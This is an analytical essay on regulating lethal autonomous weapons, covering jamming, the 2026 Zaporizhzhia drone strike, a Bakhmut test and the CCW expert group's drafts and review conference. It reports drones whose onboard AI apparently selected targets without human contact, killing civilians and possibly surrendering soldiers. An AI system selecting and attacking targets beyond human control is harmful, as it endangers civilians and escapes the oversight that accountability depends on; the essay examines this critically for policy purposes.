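A Patriot battery's crew sits beside it, so an officer can switch it back to semi-automatic mode. But the pilot of a small attack drone may be unable to take back control because the enemy is jamming her radio link. Jammers flood the drone's frequencies with noise, which blocks its video and her commands, and they can also drown out the satellite signals it uses to navigate. Safeguards that rely on a person watching and stepping in are the first to fail under jamming. Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to have software do the pilot's work.

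Armed forces can hand control to a weapon gradually. Outlook India (2026) describes drones that use onboard cameras and image recognition to keep going when they lose their link or satellite navigation. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that new interceptors could carry out much of the pursuit of Shahed-type attack drones by themselves. The ministry said the operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor does the rest.

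This works if the link lasts until somebody has seen the target. It doesn't work for a drone that has to search behind enemy lines, where jamming may cut it off long before it finds anything. The army then has to do without the drone or let it choose its own target.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the temptation to let software choose targets can be. Suppose an army sends 100 piloted drones into heavy jamming. Most lose their link, 20 destroy a military vehicle, and 1 hits a civilian vehicle by mistake. If software chooses the targets, 100 drones destroy 60 military vehicles and hit 6 civilian ones. To destroy 60 with pilots, the army would have to send 300 drones, 200 more than with software, but it would hit 3 civilian vehicles instead of 6.

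AI can shorten the time between detecting a target and acting on it, which helps most when an army has more images than its analysts can look at. Ukraine's defence ministry says it uses AI this way to support human operators. But when the software finds targets faster than people can check them, checking slows the army down, and commanders will want to do less of it.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

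On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two deaths and nine injuries. The New York Times investigated and reported that the drone had used artificial intelligence to select its target.

People chose the petrol station, but published accounts differ on who chose what to hit there. According to Outlook India's summary of the investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and the software then picked a specific target, which investigators believe was the propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. If he is right, people chose both the place and the type of object. Otherwise, they may have let the software decide what to hit there, which would be a much bigger risk to other people's lives.

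Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer on general sale, and software that appeared to recognise its target by sight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that forensic analysis showed the drone was flying without a link to an operator. This is good evidence that the drone could pick out an object by itself, but weaker evidence that it did so on 6 July, because that conclusion depends on what specialists from one side of the war inferred from damaged parts, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

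The first point is probably enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon under the CCW definition, even if its operators chose the target that day.

Some of the proposed limits would have made no difference. A cap on the number of attacks does not restrain a drone that destroys itself in its first attack. A time limit would have mattered little if the drone flew straight to the station. A geographic limit would not have helped, because the drone seems to have exploded roughly where its operators sent it.

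A limit on target types is more promising. If Russia had accepted the ICRC's rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, propane tanks at a petrol station would have been off limits, even if the station sold fuel to the Ukrainian army. But the drone reportedly exploded where it did because it failed to clear a building in flight, which could also have happened on the way to a tank or a radar. Only the ICRC's other rule, which keeps these weapons away from places where there are civilians, deals with that danger.

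Russia already had a duty not to attack civilian objects, so a new rule might not have stopped the strike, but it would have made a breach easier to prove. Under present law, Russia could claim that the station was supplying Ukrainian troops, and somebody would have to show that it wasn't. That claim would be irrelevant under a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

The operators and their commander could explain why they picked a petrol station, and the Russian state would owe reparation if the attack was unlawful. But Ukrainian investigators have only the wreckage, because the orders, the mission settings and the names of those involved are in Russia. The accountability strategy depends on whether the army that carried out the strike is willing to investigate it, and in a war like this one the victims' government can't force it to.

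### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Zaporizhzhia deaths may not have been the first caused by autonomous drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an incident two years earlier in which ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. He thinks these were probably the first such deaths. According to an Ars Technica report he cites, the incident was a one-time test by Ukraine.

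Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets of drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, he said. The deaths are plausible, since drones have killed many soldiers there, but so far the claim that these drones chose their targets without human help rests on the word of a drone maker. He has an interest in making drones sound deadly, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites no examination of wreckage to support his account.

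If the claim is true, the people who ran the test did set a limit, because they selected the area. An officer who had made sure that only enemy fighters were there could defend the launch. But an area limit doesn't protect anyone inside the area. A wounded or surrendering soldier would have been targeted like anyone else and, by Kokhanovskyy's description, killed. Of the main limits, only the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would have protected him.

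Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a wider liability problem with missions like these. The makers train a model to recognise a type of target, but nobody shows it the actual object before the drone loses contact. Once contact is lost, he argues, only the choices people made before launch can matter for liability, so operators could escape it.

That is less of a defect than he suggests, because a court or an inquiry can ask whether those choices were reasonable. An officer who told ten drones to attack anything that moved in a village would have to justify that order, even if the drones had been out of contact. Jamming does remove the evidence of why a drone hit one object and not another. An inquiry will need that evidence more when the settings were loose, so armies that expect jamming have more reason to use tighter settings.

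### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can set limits too, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can act much faster than a treaty conference because it doesn't need the agreement of Russia or anyone else. It may also know better than its customers how often its product fails. But its refusal covers only its own product, so a ministry that wants an autonomous weapon can look for a model from another company or train one itself. A government can also make refusing expensive, as Trump did by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

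Anthropic objected that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, so its objection would not apply to a much more reliable model. People who think delegating a killing is wrong in itself would still want the limit.

The Pentagon's wish to choose among lawful uses has some merit. Elected governments, unlike company managers, answer to voters and legislatures for how they fight. It would be strange if a country's rules on killing depended on which firm had won a contract. These are reasons for governments to make the rules for everyone, but they don't show that a company has to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

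A refusal can also help to settle who is to blame later. Suppose a government puts a model into a weapon after the model's maker has warned that it is too unreliable, and the weapon kills civilians. The officials who approved the weapon could not claim they had no reason to expect the deaths, because the warning would be on record. Investigators usually lack such evidence of what officials knew.

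Suppliers have the least influence over customers they don't know about. A company that sells a small computer to thousands of buyers can hardly check whether each one is building drones. A contract with the Pentagon has no effect on developers who aren't party to it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also links to a Guardian briefing of 12 September 2026, which reported Anthropic as saying that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones.

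### The December draft

A treaty would bind armies no matter who supplied them. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 included both limits and accountability but did not give them equal weight.

The draft would prohibit some uses outright, including any use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other weapons, states "should" apply the limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks. They "should" also use each weapon only against military objects and make sure it could not change its own mission significantly without human intervention. The draft used stronger wording for accountability. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

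So the duty to investigate a bad strike was firmer than the advice on how to avoid one. This favors the accountability strategy less than it seems to, because states already have to suppress violations of IHL. The "must" therefore added little to their obligations, whereas a binding cap on flight time would have been new. Other parts of the accountability strategy, such as training and controls that operators can understand, were also given only as a "should".

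### What changed by September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened it by insisting on late changes. It lists these cuts:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- the reference to ethical considerations
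- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- references to international law as a whole, leaving only IHL

The first two can be checked against the December draft. Under that draft, states were to take its rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons, and to ensure due regard for ethical considerations when people assess their legal obligations. If both provisions are gone, the final report is weaker on these points than the text the group had provisionally agreed nine months earlier.

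The third is more complicated, because none of those four words was in the December draft. States added them during 2026 and seem to have removed them at the very end, since Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking the group to preserve them in a statement to the experts. According to a transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the day before adoption the chair was defending a paragraph with terms, probably these words, that some delegations did not accept as agreed terms under IHL. A comparison of only the December draft and the final report would not show that the words were ever added.

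The last item may be slightly overstated. According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the review conference, the chair said when presenting the finished report that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. That could cover more than international humanitarian law, since human rights law still applies during war. His wording is still narrower than the December wording.

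| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with a small exception for training and countermeasures | Chair deleted the paragraph the day before adoption |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
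| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Not included | Added in a 2026 draft, then removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Weapon changing its own mission | Not significantly, without human intervention | Still covered in the near-final text, paragraph 36(d) |

Losing traceability does the most damage to accountability, because the duty to investigate is worth much less without records that investigators can follow. Losing predictability matters less if the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit remains. The ICRC (2026) had singled out that ban, in paragraph 32, as one to keep, and states were still discussing that paragraph on the last evening. The chair also told the preparatory meeting that the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

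Human Rights Watch's list of cuts doesn't include the limits on area, duration and number of attacks, which suggests they remained in some form. The restriction to targets that are military by nature, the one limit that would clearly have covered the petrol station, was already gone by August.

The chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because he thought leaving it out was better than using either "shall" or "should". Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have suggested that existing duties were optional. He left the matter for future negotiations, so Armenia, which wanted something on the transfer and diversion of these weapons, would have to wait. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

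### Two changes of wording

In the new phrase "control and human judgment", "human" applies only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended applying it to both words, with good reason, since a guidance computer also controls a weapon. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the final report does make that clear, the change in wording matters little.

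The definition also changed. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while paragraph 25 of the final report refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

His example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, though the two may well operate together. In a modern network, one sensor might spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere might confirm it, and the closest weapon might attack. The parts can change from one strike to the next, so people can't always say in advance what the "system" consists of. Sari suggests that states might have to carry out legal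 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

This makes both strategies harder to apply. It is easy to put a time limit on a munition, but harder to say what a time limit means for a network that never switches off. Naming the responsible people also becomes harder if the engineer who built a radar ten years ago counts as having built part of an autonomous weapon. But a narrow definition would let an army avoid the rules by housing the software that chooses targets separately from the warhead, so Sari is right not to assume that the breadth is a flaw.

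### Why states disagree

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing international law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects the weapons to have large advantages, including less of the harm that IHL exists to prevent. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. That is not reassuring after Zaporizhzhia, because it leaves Russia as the only judge of whether a drone with no radio link was under control.

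Turkey joined the consensus but attached conditions, which it read out on the last evening and which appear in a United Nations transcript. It understands every "must" in the report to refer to duties states already have. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the report binds it to the Protocol's rules, including the rule on legal reviews of new weapons. It also does not think the references to control require a person to have constant, direct control of a weapon at every stage. It does not want the report to serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

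Turkey's delegate added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Governments have ordinary commercial and military reasons to withhold these, but doing so would make it much harder for outsiders to find out why a weapon mistook one object for another. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, so they would have no duty to pay or explain.

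The United States also opposed a binding agreement, and its own policy's flexible standard gives it a reason to resist anything more definite. In March several states were pressing for binding language on context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). An officer who met the American standard by using her judgement at launch might not satisfy a rule that required control throughout the weapon's flight.

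Austria draws the opposite conclusion from the same differences between states. It told the preparatory meeting that if every government interprets the law for itself, there will be a great many national approaches, which could undermine the law. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It also warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not solve anything.

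The ICRC wants binding rules because the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit. The ICRC and the UN human rights office both worry that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Other states were more concerned with keeping every country in the talks. Switzerland called the near-final text the minimum it could accept, and Britain wanted to preserve the consensus. China supported further rules under the CCW, as long as they were mutually acceptable. In March 2026 its defence ministry had said that weapons using AI must remain under human control.

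### Two more years

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70, and Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 full members, a majority. Halfway through the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' own count of states that wanted a legally binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

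An even larger number of states voted for negotiations at the United Nations. In October 2026, 163 supported a resolution calling for talks on an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A year earlier, 156 had voted for a more cautious text, which asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. At least 35 of the 163 do not belong to the CCW, so their votes could not count in its talks in Geneva.

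The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision that the majority supports. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but failed to get the proposal adopted. Reuters (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that Russia's opposition in particular weakened the outcome.

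The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop it and will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing but could have been much worse. These reactions are all reasonable, because the mandate goes further than another round of talks about definitions, but the states that would not negotiate in 2026 can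 still refuse to make the result binding in 2028.

On limits, states have agreed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL and that the other weapons need control and human judgement, but not to ban weapons that target people or to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. On accountability, the near-final text still included human responsibility and a responsible human chain of command, which Armenia welcomed. But states have not agreed who should answer for a particular strike, who outside the army may see the records, or what obligations the companies have. States have accepted both strategies mainly where they repeat existing duties.

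Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write stronger rules without the states that object, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Russia says that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive, and it would certainly not sign. A strong treaty would therefore bind the states least likely to attack a petrol station with a drone, though it might still make such weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. If Russia joined a weak treaty, Ukraine could cite it against Russia, but only if somebody checked whether members were obeying it. The November conference was also supposed to review how members were carrying out the rules they already have, but procedural disagreements prevented the review.
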